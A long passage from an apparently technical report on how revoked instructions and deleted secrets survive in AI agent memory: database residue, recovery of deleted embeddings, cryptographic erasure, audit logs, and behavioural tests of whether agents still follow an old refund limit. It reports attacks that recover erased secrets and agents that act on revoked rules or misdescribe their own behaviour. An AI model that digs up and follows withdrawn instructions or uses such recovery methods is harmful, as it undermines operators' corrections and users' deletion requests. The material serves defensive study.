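Many caches also delete entries after a fixed time. This limits how long an old entry can be used, but if a cache keeps approvals for a day, the agent can still pay out under the old limit for a day. Uber found that waiting for entries to expire wasn't good enough. It added a service that follows changes in the database and, usually within a second, replaces the cached entry with a marker showing that it is invalid.

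Prompt caches are much safer. They store the model's processing of the beginning of a prompt, so that the next call with the same beginning costs less. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, the cached part runs from the tool descriptions through the system prompt to the messages, and lasts five minutes after its last use or, for a higher price, an hour. If an instruction in the system prompt changes, the beginning no longer matches, so the model processes the whole request again and can't reuse its processing of the old instruction. The old text stays in use only if some server still sends it, for instance because nobody restarted that server after the edit. Each of those calls also renews the cache entry.

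### Measuring whether the change has arrived

Meta checks its caches with a service called Polaris, which queries them as an ordinary application would. When a value changes to version 4, Polaris queries every copy of the cache for it. If one returns version 3, Polaris queries that copy again later and reports it if it is still wrong after one, five or ten minutes. Polaris waits because a copy that is a few seconds behind isn't faulty, and engineers soon ignore false alarms. By this measure, 99.99999999% of writes to Meta's main cache are consistent within five minutes, up from 99.9999% some years earlier.

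An operator could run a similar check on an agent's memory. After the June change, a program would search the memory for a few dozen typical refund questions, using the same search as the agent, and record every result stamped 1. It would repeat this after a minute, an hour and a day, and after each round of memory consolidation. The shop could then state, for example, that no test question had returned an old refund rule since 2 June.

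That statement would be weaker than Meta's because Polaris looks up a value by its exact name, whereas the results of a memory search depend on how the question is worded. A customer's phrasing may bring up a record that the test questions missed. The program also has to read the text of the results, since a stamp can be wrong. A strong model could read the results and judge whether each one would lead an agent to approve $320 on its own.

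## Deleted rows, vector indexes and backups

Deleted text often stays on the disk, because storage software usually deletes an item by marking its space as free, which is faster than overwriting it. A program that queries memory the way the agent does can't detect this text, because the software no longer returns it. Text left in an unused part of a database file doesn't affect what the shop's agent does, but it is a serious problem if it contains a customer's door code and someone steals the disk or a backup.

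### What a delete call leaves on disk

Many agent-memory tools keep their data in SQLite, a database that stores everything in ordinary files. Stanford CS145's *Case Study* gives two examples, QMD and claude-mem, which provide searchable memory for coding agents. SQLite divides a file into pages, and one page can hold several rows. When a program deletes a row, the table's index no longer points to it, but the old bytes may stay on the page. According to a reply in the forum thread *Deleted rows not in FreeList*, programs can't control this unless they turn on secure overwriting.

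That setting, secure_delete, replaces deleted content with zeros, but SQLite normally leaves it off to save disk writes. The operator has to turn it on before deleting anything, or run the VACUUM command afterwards. Copies can still remain elsewhere. SQLite can write recent changes to a separate log first, and *Secure delete in SQLite* warns that old content may stay there. The full-text search index also keeps entries for deleted rows until a later merge removes them, though SQLite 3.42 added an option to remove them at once, according to Phoronix's *SQLite 3.42 Released With "Secure Delete" Command*.

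Overwriting a file on a solid-state drive doesn't reliably erase the old data. Ratliff, Goh and colleagues explain in *HOLEPUNCH* that these drives spread writes across their memory so that no part wears out early. New data for a file may therefore go to a different physical page while the old page keeps its contents, and the operating system can't see which physical pages the drive used.

Ameur and colleagues tested deletion in mem0 2.2.1 with its default storage. They gave it six user messages, two of which contained secrets: a door code with the building manager's name, and a confirmation number from a vet. The software wrote 11 memories. The researchers searched for each topic and deleted every match, three memories in all. No live memory mentioned a secret any more, but all three secrets were still in the files, partly because mem0's delete operation writes the text of the deleted memory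 into a history database. The vector store's SQLite file still contained deleted text too. In a run with 60 messages, mem0 deleted 20 memories, and six secrets remained in the history database.

Mem0's *Remove Memories Safely* recommends verifying a deletion by searching again or by checking the dashboard or logs. In this test, a new search would have found nothing.

### Deleted vectors

Vector databases also keep deleted items because of how their indexes work. Most use an index called HNSW, a graph that links each embedding to its nearest neighbours. A search follows these links towards the query. Removing an embedding would break some of the paths, so the software marks it as deleted and leaves it out of the results. *Curator* (2024) describes how a new embedding may later overwrite the deleted one.

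Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost Vectors*, tested what someone could recover before that happens. They put 5,000 Wikipedia excerpts into each of three systems, deleted 500, and read the index files directly:

- ChromaDB returned nothing for the deleted items, but its index file still contained all 500 embeddings, practically unchanged.
- The FAISS index they used has no delete operation at all, so an application has to keep its own list of items to ignore.
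- Weaviate's file format prevented them from extracting anything. Its disk use grew from 52.5 to 55.4 megabytes after the deletions, which is only weak evidence that the embeddings were still there.

People can't read an embedding directly, so the researchers used Vec2Text to reconstruct the text. This model guesses a text, compares the guess's embedding with the target embedding, and corrects the guess. The results depended heavily on the kind of text.

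| Deleted text | Records | Recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia biographies of living people | 98 | 25.5% of personal names, 46.4% of places |
| Invented clinical records | 1,000 | 49.9% of surnames, 28.0% of diagnoses, no birth dates or record numbers |
| Real intensive-care notes | 100 | Almost nothing |

The reconstructions of the Wikipedia excerpts had an average ROUGE-L score of 0.207, on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures how much of the original's word sequence the copy preserves. About a third of that score may come from Vec2Text writing plausible English, because it still scored 0.073 on embeddings with so much added noise that they no longer resembled the originals. In a stricter test on 50 deleted records whose names appeared in no live record, Vec2Text recovered a name from nine. It failed on the intensive-care notes more because of the model than because of the storage. After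 extra training on medical text, it scored 0.232 on the notes that the researchers retained.

The model recovered no birth dates or record numbers, so it might reveal that directive s was about refunds but not the figure. An attacker who can guess the wording may learn much more. Ameur and colleagues used the deleted embedding to rank each planted sentence against 99 versions with other numbers and names, and identified the right one for 26 of 35 secrets.

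Chakraborttii and colleagues also report that rebuilding the index gave no protection, but that result applies to an attacker who had already copied it. A rebuild that leaves out the deleted embeddings should remove them from the current file. It doesn't change existing backups, and the researchers recovered text from backups just as well as from the live system.

### What the agent can still reach

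An agent that reads memory only through search can see almost none of this, and Mukkuzhi and colleagues never retrieved a deleted record that way. But an agent may be able to reach leftover text by other means.

| Where the old text remains | When the agent could read it |
|---|---|
| Free database pages | If it has a tool that opens raw files |
| mem0's history database | If it has a file tool or a database tool |
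| Embeddings marked as deleted | Practically never, since search skips them |
| Run logs | If it can search them |
| Response cache | If a new request matches an old one |
| Backups | After someone restores one |

When an agent has shell access, old instructions left on disk are more than a confidentiality problem, because the agent may find and follow them. If it searches the whole disk for "refund", it may find the old directive in the history database, in plain text and with nothing to show that the operator has withdrawn it.

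Backups are a risk even for agents without a shell. Suppose the shop lowers its limit on 1 June and a server fails on the 5th. If an engineer restores the backup from 31 May, the agent gets back the fact f, the summary r and the playbook entry p, and the store loses every mark and tombstone added since. The restored store would look consistent because it contains no record of the change.

*LEDGER* (Islam, Shuvo and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory layer that handles part of this problem. A language model proposes facts, and fixed rules decide which value is current and what a deletion removes. A deletion erases the value, leaves a tombstone that doesn't contain it, and blocks the messages it came from, so replaying them after a crash can't restore it. In tests where the request only described the fact to forget, no deleted value reached the answering model. However, the value remains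 in any earlier snapshots, response cache entries or run logs that contain it. LEDGER also saves its tombstones in the same file as its memories, so a snapshot from before the deletion has the value but no tombstone. An operator should therefore keep the list of changes separately from the backups and apply it to any restored store before the agent starts.

### Erasing text by destroying its key

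Nobody can overwrite every backup and every worn page of a drive. The usual alternative is to encrypt each item before storing it and destroy the key when the item must be deleted. The encrypted copies remain, but they can't be read without the key.

Chakraborttii and colleagues propose encrypting a user's embeddings when a deletion request arrives and then discarding the key. This took 2.5 milliseconds for 500 embeddings and reduced the recovery of personal details to zero. But because the encryption happens only after the request, anything copied earlier remains readable, including unencrypted embeddings in old backups.

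Encrypting everything from the start avoids this problem but requires many keys. Ratliff and colleagues generate file keys with a puncturable pseudorandom function, and Ameur and colleagues use the same tool for memories in LinEra. A pseudorandom function takes a secret and a public tag and returns a value that looks random to anyone without the secret. If the function is puncturable, the software can replace the secret with a new one that still works for every tag except those it has excluded.

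The construction is a binary tree. With 3-bit tags it has eight leaves, from 000 to 111. The software stores one random seed at the root and computes the two seeds below any node x with a hash function:

G₀(x) = SHA-256(0 ‖ x) and G₁(x) = SHA-256(1 ‖ x),

where ‖ joins two strings. The key for tag 010 comes from going left, right and left again:

F(S, 010) = G₀(G₁(G₀(S))).

To forget 010, the software computes the seeds that branch off this path, saves them, and destroys the root. It keeps only three nodes:

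| Node kept | Tags whose keys it still gives |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100, 101, 110, 111 |
| 00 | 000, 001 |
| 011 | 011 |

The other seven keys still work. To compute the key for 010, a thief would need the seed at node 01. The closest seed in the stolen file is the one at 011, which is a SHA-256 hash of the seed at 01, and nobody knows how to reverse SHA-256. LinEra uses 32-bit tags, so forgetting one item adds at most 32 seeds of 40 bytes each.

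### Keys that follow the lineage graph

With an independent key for each memory, destroying the key of s would leave f and r readable. LinEra therefore makes each memory's key depend on its parents' keys. In the shop, leaving out r's other parents and some labels that go into the formula,

k_s = F(S, t_s),
k_r = HKDF(k_s ‖ F(S, t_r)),
k_p = HKDF(k_r ‖ F(S, t_p)),

where HKDF is a standard function that mixes secret material into a new key. Suppose s has the tag 010. Once the software has punctured that tag, it can't compute k_s, so it can't compute k_r or k_p either. The fact f, the approval c and the log line l become unreadable in the same way. The whole closure is gone, including copies in backups, and the software didn't have to find any of it.

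Because the term F(S, t_r) gives r its own puncture point, the operator can forget r, and p with it, while s stays readable. LinEra also encrypts embeddings in groups of up to 64, under a key that depends on every member's key. Before it forgets a memory, it decrypts the group, and afterwards it rebuilds the group without the forgotten items. Older copies of the group can no longer be decrypted.

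All this depends on the old secret being gone. If the nightly backup includes S, anyone with that backup can compute every key that existed on that date. Chakraborttii and colleagues found that deleting a key from an SQLite table can leave it in a free page, where a thief could find it along with the data. Ratliff and colleagues keep a master key in a TPM, a tamper-resistant chip, and encrypt the rest of their key material under it. Ameur and colleagues similarly suggest a hardware security module or a TPM-sealed file.

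This method deletes too much to use for the refund limit, because it would also remove the record of the correct $320 approval. It suits the door code, which nobody needs to look up again.

### The recovery test

Ameur and colleagues also tested other methods with the attack that had recovered nothing under LinEra's sound rule. They used the same 35 secrets from the run with the 1.5-billion-parameter writer. The attacker searched for the exact secret in memories it could read or decrypt and in the raw bytes of the files, tried to identify it from embeddings, and looked for surviving memories that mentioned the secret's topic.

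| Method | Exact secret in a readable memory | In raw bytes | From embeddings | Topic in a surviving memory | Any of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deletion | 14 | 35 | 26 | 22 | 35 |
| A separate key for each memory | 14 | 0 | 8 | 22 | 22 |
| LinEra, sound rule | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Separate keys removed everything that the storage software had left behind, but not the text that the model had written from the secrets. Using one key for every five sessions, modelled on the proposal by Chakraborttii and colleagues, gave the same results as separate keys. With the larger writer, Qwen2.5-7B, the attacker recovered some information about 70 of 71 secrets after ordinary deletion, 67 with separate keys and none with LinEra. Separate keys did worse with this writer because it copies secrets word for word more often.

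The comparison somewhat favors LinEra, because the other methods deleted only the original message. A system with a separate key for each memory could follow the same lineage graph, destroy every descendant's key, and presumably also reach zero. Both approaches need a complete record of each memory's parents. LinEra's practical advantage is that one small change to the secret covers the original message and all its descendants, so a crash or programming error halfway through can't leave some descendants readable.

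The encryption takes little time. In a plain Python prototype with a million items, writing an item took 0.28 milliseconds, reading one took 0.16, and forgetting one took about 9. Searching was the slowest common operation at 326 milliseconds, because the prototype compares the query with every embedding. After 100 deletions, the secret had grown to 95 kilobytes. Re-encrypting the whole store under a new secret took a minute and shrank the secret back to a single seed.

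Forgetting takes longer when memories build on other memories. In a store of 100,000 items with long chains, a typical message had 13,023 descendants, and forgetting it took 60 milliseconds. Losing the descendants is a much bigger problem than the delay, as the fan-in law predicts, and rewriting them takes further model calls.

### What the guarantee leaves out

Ameur and colleagues prove that LinEra meets their definition of unrecoverability. The attacker's advantage over guessing which of two texts a forgotten memory contained is at most

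(2·q_G·|Φ|·(n + 1) + 2·q_H·N) / 2²⁵⁶ + 2C·Adv_enc.

Here q_G and q_H count how often the attacker evaluates the two hash functions, |Φ| is the number of items the operator forgets, n is the tag length, N is the number of keys and C is the number of encrypted copies that matter. Adv_enc is the advantage against the encryption scheme. Even with 2⁶⁴ evaluations of each function and about a billion forgotten items and keys, the first term is below 2⁻¹⁵⁵, because every key in the closure is a hash of at least one random 256-bit value that the attacker has never seen. This proof treats the hash functions as perfectly random. A second proof avoids that assumption but gives a weaker bound.

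The weak points are therefore outside the mathematics. The limits of the sound rule still apply, so a secret may remain in the model's weights, independent sources or copies exported earlier. It can also be in the computer's working memory at the moment of deletion. Data can also bypass the lineage graph, for example through a tool that reads memory without going through LinEra.

The lineage graph also remains visible, because LinEra needs each item's list of parents to compute a key. It stores these lists unencrypted, along with sizes and creation times. A thief who took the shop's data store would learn that somebody saved a short item on 2 March, that five others came from it, and that the operator later made all of them unreadable. This is harmless for a refund limit, but for a patient's record, the date and the number of follow-up notes might be revealing.

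### Audit trails and closed archives

A shop that erases everything can't show afterwards why its agent approved $320 in April. Ding and colleagues point out that keeping records and deleting them conflict directly in append-only ledgers, where no one can fulfil a deletion request without breaking the rule against altering past entries.

One way around this is to put a hash of each action's details in the ledger instead of the details themselves. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a design in which the permanent log entry for each action contains this hash, a hash of the previous entry, and basic facts such as the time and the tool. The software encrypts the details and stores them separately. If the operator destroys the key to one action's details, the chain of hashes still shows that the action took place and that nobody has edited the log.

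The keys in this design come from a hierarchy. A master secret gives a key for each batch of actions, and the batch key gives a key for each action:

K_batch = HKDF(master, batch number),
k_action = HKDF(K_batch, action number).

This lets an operator show an auditor three actions out of a thousand by handing over three keys, but it also makes deletion harder. Bindschaedler and colleagues warn that deleting an action's key doesn't help while the batch key exists, since anyone with the batch key can compute it again. The master secret can likewise regenerate the batch key, so an operator would also have to replace the master secret and re-encrypt whatever should survive, or generate the keys with a puncturable function instead.

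Someone who suspects that an entry recorded the $500 limit, and knows the rest of the details, can also confirm the guess by hashing the suspected text and comparing the result with the stored hash. Mixing a random value into the details before hashing, and destroying that value along with the key, would prevent this.

When a directive is revised, it is simpler to keep the old version in an archive that people can read and the agent can't. LEDGER does this in a small way by keeping rejected values for audit but never returning them in searches. This keeps them from the agent only if every read goes through LEDGER, because an agent with a file tool could open the underlying file.

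A stronger version encrypts the archive under a key that never reaches the agent's server and puts it on separate storage that the agent's account has no credentials for. The shop would copy s, c and l there before removing them from the agent's memory. Staff could then answer a question about April's refunds, or give the agent the one decision it needs, with the date and the rule that applied at the time. Backups of the agent's memory need the same protection because they contain the same text.

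An archive like this keeps the old limit from guiding the agent, but it gives a thief one more place to look for the door code. The shop should leave the code out of the archive and record only that a deletion took place, unless it has a legal duty to keep more.

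## Testing whether the agent still uses the old instruction

In a behavioural test, the operator sends the agent a request that the old and new rules would decide differently, and checks what the agent does. The test covers whatever reaches the model, including files nobody listed and sentences whose effect is hard to judge by reading, such as "small refunds do not need sign-off". A search of the agent's memory covers only the stores on the operator's list, and finds only text that someone recognises as left over from the old instruction. A behavioural test would catch the agents that Yao and colleagues studied, which acted on a revoked preference without ever printing it.

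Behaviour can also show that a deletion worked. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), agents explored a world of blocks for 30 hours and wrote what they learned in memory files. One agent's notes described how to get more blocks by throwing a rock hard enough. After the researchers erased every mention of this technique, the agent built an average of two towers instead of six. Its scores on three other goals didn't change, so the edit hadn't damaged its memory more generally.

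### Asking the agent about its rules

The quickest test is to ask the agent for the refund limit. If it says $500, the old rule survives somewhere. An answer of $100 is much weaker evidence that the old rule is gone, because an agent can quote the June directive and still follow the old limit in the summary when a customer wants $150 back. Ding and colleagues cite a study in which agents recalled a user's correction and still violated it most of the time.

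Models are also poor at describing their own behaviour. Four models in *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026) stated the same absolute rule against giving advice on poisoning animals, yet their scores for keeping to it ranged from 0.21 to 0.72. According to *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models' descriptions of their own behaviour mostly reflect how AI systems behave in general. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), models learned a behaviour much earlier in training than they learned to report it accurately. All three studies concern behaviour that comes from training, whereas an agent that reads its rules from a file can quote the file. But the quotation doesn't show which text in its context the agent used to decide on a refund.

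General questions miss a lot of what an agent has stored. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) planted 83 personal details in accounts on five commercial agents, then deleted the chats but kept the saved memory. ChatGPT revealed 31% of the details when asked generally what it remembered, and 71% when asked about each detail in turn. In one case, Copilot denied having a user's birth date, then revealed it when prompted differently.

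The researchers also deleted the saved memories, waited 48 hours and asked about each detail again. ChatGPT still revealed the planted value in 26.7% of its answers, Copilot in 23.8%, Replika in 13.4%, Claude in 0.6% and Gemini in none. In a second set of accounts, where the planted text contained phrases such as "remember this", Gemini's rate was 7.9% and Claude's 5.0%. But the researchers didn't ask the same questions in accounts that had never received the details, so some correct answers may have been guesses. This is much more likely for relationship status than for ulcerative colitis.

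### A matched agent that never saw the secret

Saleh and colleagues built the missing comparison into AfterDeleteBench. Each test case has two agents with the same model, settings and background records. One receives an invented secret, after which the software summarises its memory and deletes the original record. The other receives a neutral message and goes through the same steps. An automated questioner with access only to the replies then asks each agent for the secret and submits an answer.

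For case i, let R be 1 if the submitted answer matches the secret exactly and 0 otherwise. The effect of having seen the secret, over N cases, is

ΔRec = (1/N) Σᵢ (Rᵢ,exposed − Rᵢ,clean).

With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one direct question recovered the secret in 68.0% of 200 cases built from familiar templates and 64.0% of 200 built from new ones. It recovered none from the 200 matched agents in either set. The 95% intervals for the two differences run from 61.5 to 74.5 points and from 57.5 to 70.5. Results varied with the way the original records held the secret:

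| How the records held the secret | Recovered, familiar templates | Recovered, new templates |
|---|---|---|
| One record stated it | 48 of 50 | 44 of 50 |
| Several records restated it | 38 of 50 | 36 of 50 |
| A record stated it and others held related clues | 50 of 50 | 48 of 50 |
| Separate records held its parts | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

(The zeros in the last row depend on how the records present the parts, as the later experiment with labelled components showed.)

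Longer questioning added little. The best scripts, which could ask up to ten questions, recovered the secret only 5.5 and 10.5 points more often, and two questioners trained by reinforcement learning did no better. Of 3,088 recoveries across all the questioners, 3,081 came on the first question. These agents could see the secret and had no reason to withhold it. Yao and colleagues, by contrast, told their agents to forget an item. On one set of tasks, an ordinary request never recovered the item because the request didn't call for it. Asking the agents what they had been told to forget recovered the item in at least 87% of cases on every set.

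AfterDeleteBench separates three events that a single score would combine: the agent reveals the secret, the software writes the recovered secret back into memory, and the agent reveals it again in a fresh session. To measure the effect of the write, the researchers took agents that had just revealed the secret and continued each one both with and without the write. On familiar templates, 64 of 76 Qwen agents revealed the secret again without the write, and all 76 did with it. The write made no difference for Mistral-7B (72 of 74 either way) and almost none for Phi-3-medium (78 of 78 without the write, 77 with it).

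For Qwen at least, a test can therefore strengthen the traces of the old instruction it is meant to detect. An operator can avoid this by testing a copy of the agent's memory and discarding it afterwards. The test also needs a dummy payment tool, or it will issue real refunds.

### Disclosures that the scoring program missed

AfterDeleteBench first reported that Mistral and Phi-3 had revealed nothing. The models were supposed to put the answer inside a nested field called final_prediction, but the scoring program looked for it one level up. Saleh and colleagues hadn't kept the raw replies from those runs, so nobody can tell what the models revealed.

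The test was repeated on new cases, and the replies were kept. When the requested format didn't match the one the scoring program expected, both models again had an official score of zero, although on familiar templates the secret appeared in 77 of 104 replies from Mistral and 78 of 104 from Phi-3. When the formats matched, the official rates were 72.1% for Mistral and 75.0% for Phi-3.

A mismatched format could also reverse a result. With matching formats, writing the secret back raised Qwen's score for later recall from 64 to 76 out of 76. The same write seemed to lower the score from 72 to 55 when the formats didn't match, even though all 76 raw replies contained the secret in both conditions. An operator who trusted the second result would wrongly conclude that writing a secret into memory makes an agent less likely to repeat it.

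A test of refunds can avoid most of this trouble by counting payments instead of parsing answers. The shop should still keep every reply and tool call. It also needs to run the test on an agent known to have the old rule, because a test that finds no violations there can't be relied on to find them in other agents.

### Refunds of $90, $150 and $450

The paired design needs some changes for a directive. Agents don't guess an invented code by chance, so the clean agents in AfterDeleteBench scored zero. But an agent can easily approve a refund without having read the March directive. Yao and colleagues had the same problem in their preference test, so they measured residue relative to the clean agents' 32% rather than zero.

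The shop could compare three agents that use the same model, standing instructions and tools:

- the current agent, with its memory as it stands after the change
- a control that has only ever had the $100 rule
- a copy restored from the backup of 31 May, which still has the old rule and hasn't read the new one

Each agent receives requests for $90, $150 and $450. Both rules allow $90, so those requests show whether the agent still issues the refunds it should. Without them, an agent that sent everything to a supervisor would get a perfect score. *Deny Without Disabling* includes the same check. The larger amounts show whether the old limit is still in use, and two of them are more informative than one. Suppose that the agents approve these refunds without a supervisor:

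| Agent | $90 | $150 | $450 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy from 31 May | 100 of 100 | 97 of 100 | 96 of 100 |
| Current agent | 99 of 100 | 12 of 100 | 1 of 100 |
| Control with only the $100 rule | 99 of 100 | 2 of 100 | 1 of 100 |

The current agent almost never approves $450, so it is probably no longer using the $500 figure. But it approves $150 six times as often as the control does, which suggests that something like r is making $150 look small. A test with only $450 requests would have missed this difference.

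The wording of the test requests should vary as much as that of real ones. Some customers state the amount first, while others mention it partway through a long complaint. Some will say that an earlier refund of $320 went through without approval, which could lead the agent to retrieve record c. Each request should start a fresh session so that one decision can't influence the next.

Building the control is the hard part, because the current agent has months of memories about products and customers, and a new agent given only the June directive would differ from it in more than refund history. The shop can load the control with the same catalogue and customer records and leave out anything about refund limits, but the match will be imperfect. For a closer match, the shop could run two copies of an agent from the start, give one a harmless test rule, withdraw the rule some weeks later and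 compare the two.

The habit of offering refunds too early calls for a comparison of frequencies, because any agent will sometimes offer a refund first, and may be right to. The shop could give the current agent 200 complaints, give the same 200 to a control that never learned the routine, and count how often each offers a refund before asking a question. Suppose the counts are 24 and 10, or 12% and 5%. The difference is 7 points, and its 90% interval is

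0.07 ± 1.645 × √(0.12 × 0.88/200 + 0.05 × 0.95/200),

or roughly 2.4 to 11.6 points. Some of the habit has survived.

If both agents offered an early refund 10 times, the interval would be 3.6 points either side of zero. The shop could then say that any remaining difference is probably under 5 points, if it had chosen that margin beforehand. Failing to find a significant difference isn't enough, since a very small test would also find none. Yao and colleagues acknowledge this about their own comparison of agents that sample their words at random.

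Someone also has to decide whether each reply offered a refund too early. If a language model does the judging, the shop should hide which agent wrote each reply and check how often the model flags the control's replies. Yao and colleagues dropped an AI judge that reported leaks in 34% of replies from agents that had never seen the item.

### How much 200 clean trials prove

The calculation used for canaries also works for test results. After n independent trials without a failure, the highest failure rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is

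p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

| Trials | Failures | Failure rate, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | at most 13.9% |
| 59 | 0 | at most 5.0% |
| 200 | 0 | at most 1.5% |
| 200 | 1 | at most 2.3% |
| 1,000 | 0 | at most 0.3% |

If the shop gets 1,000 requests a month for amounts between the new and old limits, an error rate of 1.5% would mean 15 wrong approvals. That error rate may be acceptable for refunds, but not for an agent that can delete backups.

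The trials also have to be independent. Suppose the shop writes 10 scenarios and has a model reword each one 20 times. If the agent handles all versions of a scenario alike, the shop has 10 trials instead of 200, and the bound rises from 1.5% to 26%. New scenarios therefore help much more than new wordings of the same one.

The bound covers only situations like those in the test. Suppose the playbook entry p comes up only when a customer mentions a broken kettle, as 1% of customers do. An agent that got all of those requests wrong would still pass a test of 200 randomly chosen requests 13% of the time. To cover such cases, the shop can use the lineage graph to write requests that might bring up each artifact in the closure of s. With 59 clean trials of each kind of request, it can bound the failure rate for each at about 5%.

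The old test result is out of date once the model, standing instructions or search settings change, and a round of memory consolidation can also make it out of date. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* points out that an audit of what remains in memory after deletion didn't test whether the content returned later. The shop should rerun a smaller version of the test after each such change or consolidation.

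### When search doesn't return the old item

An agent may pass a test because its search happened not to return the old instruction. In *StaleBench*, when memory held two versions of a fact, search returned the outdated one 53% of the time. At that rate, an agent that followed the old instruction whenever search returned it would still pass almost half of single trials. Repeating a request in the same words doesn't help much, because the same query usually returns the same records.

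*MemCut* measures how much this hides. It asks about a deleted fact in two ways. In the first, the agent uses its own search, and the share of facts it gets right is called native recovery (Nat). In the second, the same model receives every surviving item that came from the fact's evidence, and its score is called residual recovery (Res). The share of the remaining risk that an ordinary test misses is at least

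(Res − Nat) / Res.

In a store that kept every message word for word, this share was 5–9% before any deletion. Deleting only the messages that stated the fact raised it to 39–42%. Also deleting ten related messages chosen by a language model raised it to 76–82%. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as the model, the agent could answer only 10.3% of the questions after these deletions, but the remaining messages contained enough information to answer 44.3%.

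The clean-up made the test less reliable because both used the store's search to find related messages. The messages that survived the clean-up were ones the search tended to miss, so the test could miss them too. A shop would have the same problem if it cleared its agent's memory by searching for "refund" and then tested the agent with refund requests.

The shop can borrow the second method by putting each item it has decided to keep from the closure of s directly into the agent's context, along with the June directive and a request for a $150 refund. This shows what the agent would do if a customer's wording ever made search return the item. If the agent approves the refund after reading r, the shop should rewrite r, even if search never returned it during the ordinary test. The method covers only items the shop has found, so the shop still needs the ordinary test.

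### Whether the cause is in memory or in the weights

If the agent still approves $150 refunds, the operator has to find out why. *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models* (Raeesi and Roed, 2026) separates answers that depend on search from those that don't by testing one model with the full database, with a fact deleted, and with the fact deleted and search turned off. With search off, a correct answer must come from the weights or a guess. If the answer is correct only when search is on, something that search returned helped to produce it.

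Across 12,228 tests, the model gave the deleted answer only 0.11% of the time without search. With search on, it gave the answer 0.7% to 13.6% of the time, depending on the database. The rate was highest for databases with near-duplicates of the deleted entries. After the researchers deleted the entry for the capital of the United States, the model could still find Washington, D.C. in an entry for the seat of its government. With those databases, the model had answered only about 33% of questions correctly before the deletions, so it kept roughly two fifths of its normal accuracy.

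The 0.11% figure is weak evidence about ordinary models, because this model has only 382 million parameters and its developers trained it to keep facts in the database instead of its weights. In *Memory as a cache* (2026), small models trained to copy rare words were correct about 60% of the time. Deleting the memory of the relevant text lowered that by 23 percentage points. Of the remaining points, 18 came from memory of the passage the model was currently reading, and 19 came from the weights and the passage itself.

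The shop can make a similar comparison by rerunning the failed requests with only the June directive in the context and memory search turned off. If the agent sends them to a supervisor, the cause was in memory. If it still approves them, the cause is the model's training, the standing instructions or an unclear directive, and cleaning memory further won't help. The agent may well still approve the early refunds in this test.

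A cautious model might send a $450 refund to a supervisor because of its training, whatever its memory contains, so the shop should also test an agent with no refund rule. If that agent refuses as often as the current one, the test doesn't show whether the June directive arrived. Nakayashiki removed a still-valid constraint from agents' memories, and their decisions went against the current record in only 32 of 150 episodes. The agents could still look up some of the sources, which probably explains part of this result, but their good decisions didn't depend on that one memory.

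Once the shop knows that memory is the cause, it can look for the item responsible. *ConMem* (2026) runs the same model on a request with and without a single memory, then assesses separately which answer is better and whether the memory caused the difference, since two runs can differ by chance. The act of editing memory can also change behaviour, regardless of the new content. In *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It* (2026), researchers replaced a robot's stored history with one that pointed to the opposite target. The robot went for the new target in all 48 trials with each of two control programs. To check that the replacement procedure wasn't responsible, they also took each history out and put the same one back. The robot then succeeded in all 48 trials with one program and 47 of 48 with the other.

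The equivalent test in the shop would be to swap r for a summary written under the June directive and, as a check, for an identical copy of r. Removing one item at a time can miss the cause if two items are each enough to produce the approval. If the agent approves $150 after reading either r or c, it will still approve the $150 when only r is removed. In that case, the shop should remove all the suspected items and add them back one by one.

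An agent that still uses the old instruction may be reading a copy that an earlier clean-up missed. *Knowing the Store* traced some outdated answers to duplicates of replaced records that nobody had marked as outdated. After the researchers marked the 35 duplicates they found, GPT-4.1 mini's rate of outdated answers fell from 15% to 3%.

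## Deletion receipts and the record on erasure compliance

An operator can search its own disks and test copies of its agent, but a customer who has asked the shop to erase her door code usually can't, and neither can an auditor checking when the refund limit changed. They have to rely on evidence from the operator, such as a deletion receipt, a signed log, a statement from tamper-resistant hardware or proof that it destroyed a key. Any of these can show that a particular step took place, but none can rule out another copy. Outsiders therefore have to take much on trust, and agents and companies have a poor record of carrying out deletion requests.

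### What a receipt proves

A deletion receipt is a record that software removed certain items at a certain time, with a cryptographic seal that reveals later changes. *SuperLocalMemory 4.0* (2026) describes a fairly careful version for agent memory. The software keeps a register of the stores that hold some form of each memory. When someone deletes a fact, the software records a pending erasure for every store on the register, writes a tombstone (a deletion marker) and has each store remove its entries. It then queries the stores' tables again to check whether the entries are gone, and seals the results in a receipt. If any store still holds something, the receipt marks the erasure as incomplete. The process does not cover backups or copies on other machines.

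Querying the tables again is better evidence of deletion than a note that the delete command ran, but it covers only stores on the register. If nobody had registered mem0's history database, for example, the software could issue an accurate receipt while the deleted text was still in that database. A receipt for one record can also be accurate while the text survives in a summary. *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* reports that some of its planted strings survived this way.

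The seal has limits too. On current databases it is an HMAC, a code computed from the receipt and a secret key K:

tag = HMAC(K, receipt).

Checking the tag requires K, the same key that creates it. A customer can't check her receipt unless the operator gives her K, and then she could also forge one. A public-key signature avoids this, because anyone can check it but only the operator can produce it. The signature still proves only that the operator made the statement, which may be false. On older databases the software uses a hash without a key, so anyone who edits the receipt can recompute the hash.

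ForgetAgent, which P. Singhal published in 2026, is another receipt design for agents. According to Ameur and colleagues, it issues receipts and deletes an item logically across the layers of an agent's memory, meaning that the software no longer returns the item. They class it with methods that rely on the store behaving honestly afterwards. Singhal calls the deletion "verifiable" in the paper's title, but the paper appeared in a general engineering journal, the *International Journal for Research in Applied Science and Engineering Technology*. Publication there is weak evidence that cryptographers have examined the design, so an operator should want an independent test before relying on it.

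Other certificates cover even less. *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (2026) discusses Reglos, which tests whether a reader still uses an item after a tombstone marks it as deleted, and MemGov, which certifies that the memories it returns meet certain constraints. Neither checks for copies left elsewhere, such as in a prompt or a skill.

### Signed logs and attested hardware

An operator who keeps receipts in an ordinary file could delete one or add one with a false date. A signed append-only log makes this detectable. Suppose the shop has issued four receipts with hashes h₁ to h₄. The software hashes them in pairs and then hashes the results:

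root = H(H(h₁ ‖ h₂) ‖ H(h₃ ‖ h₄)).

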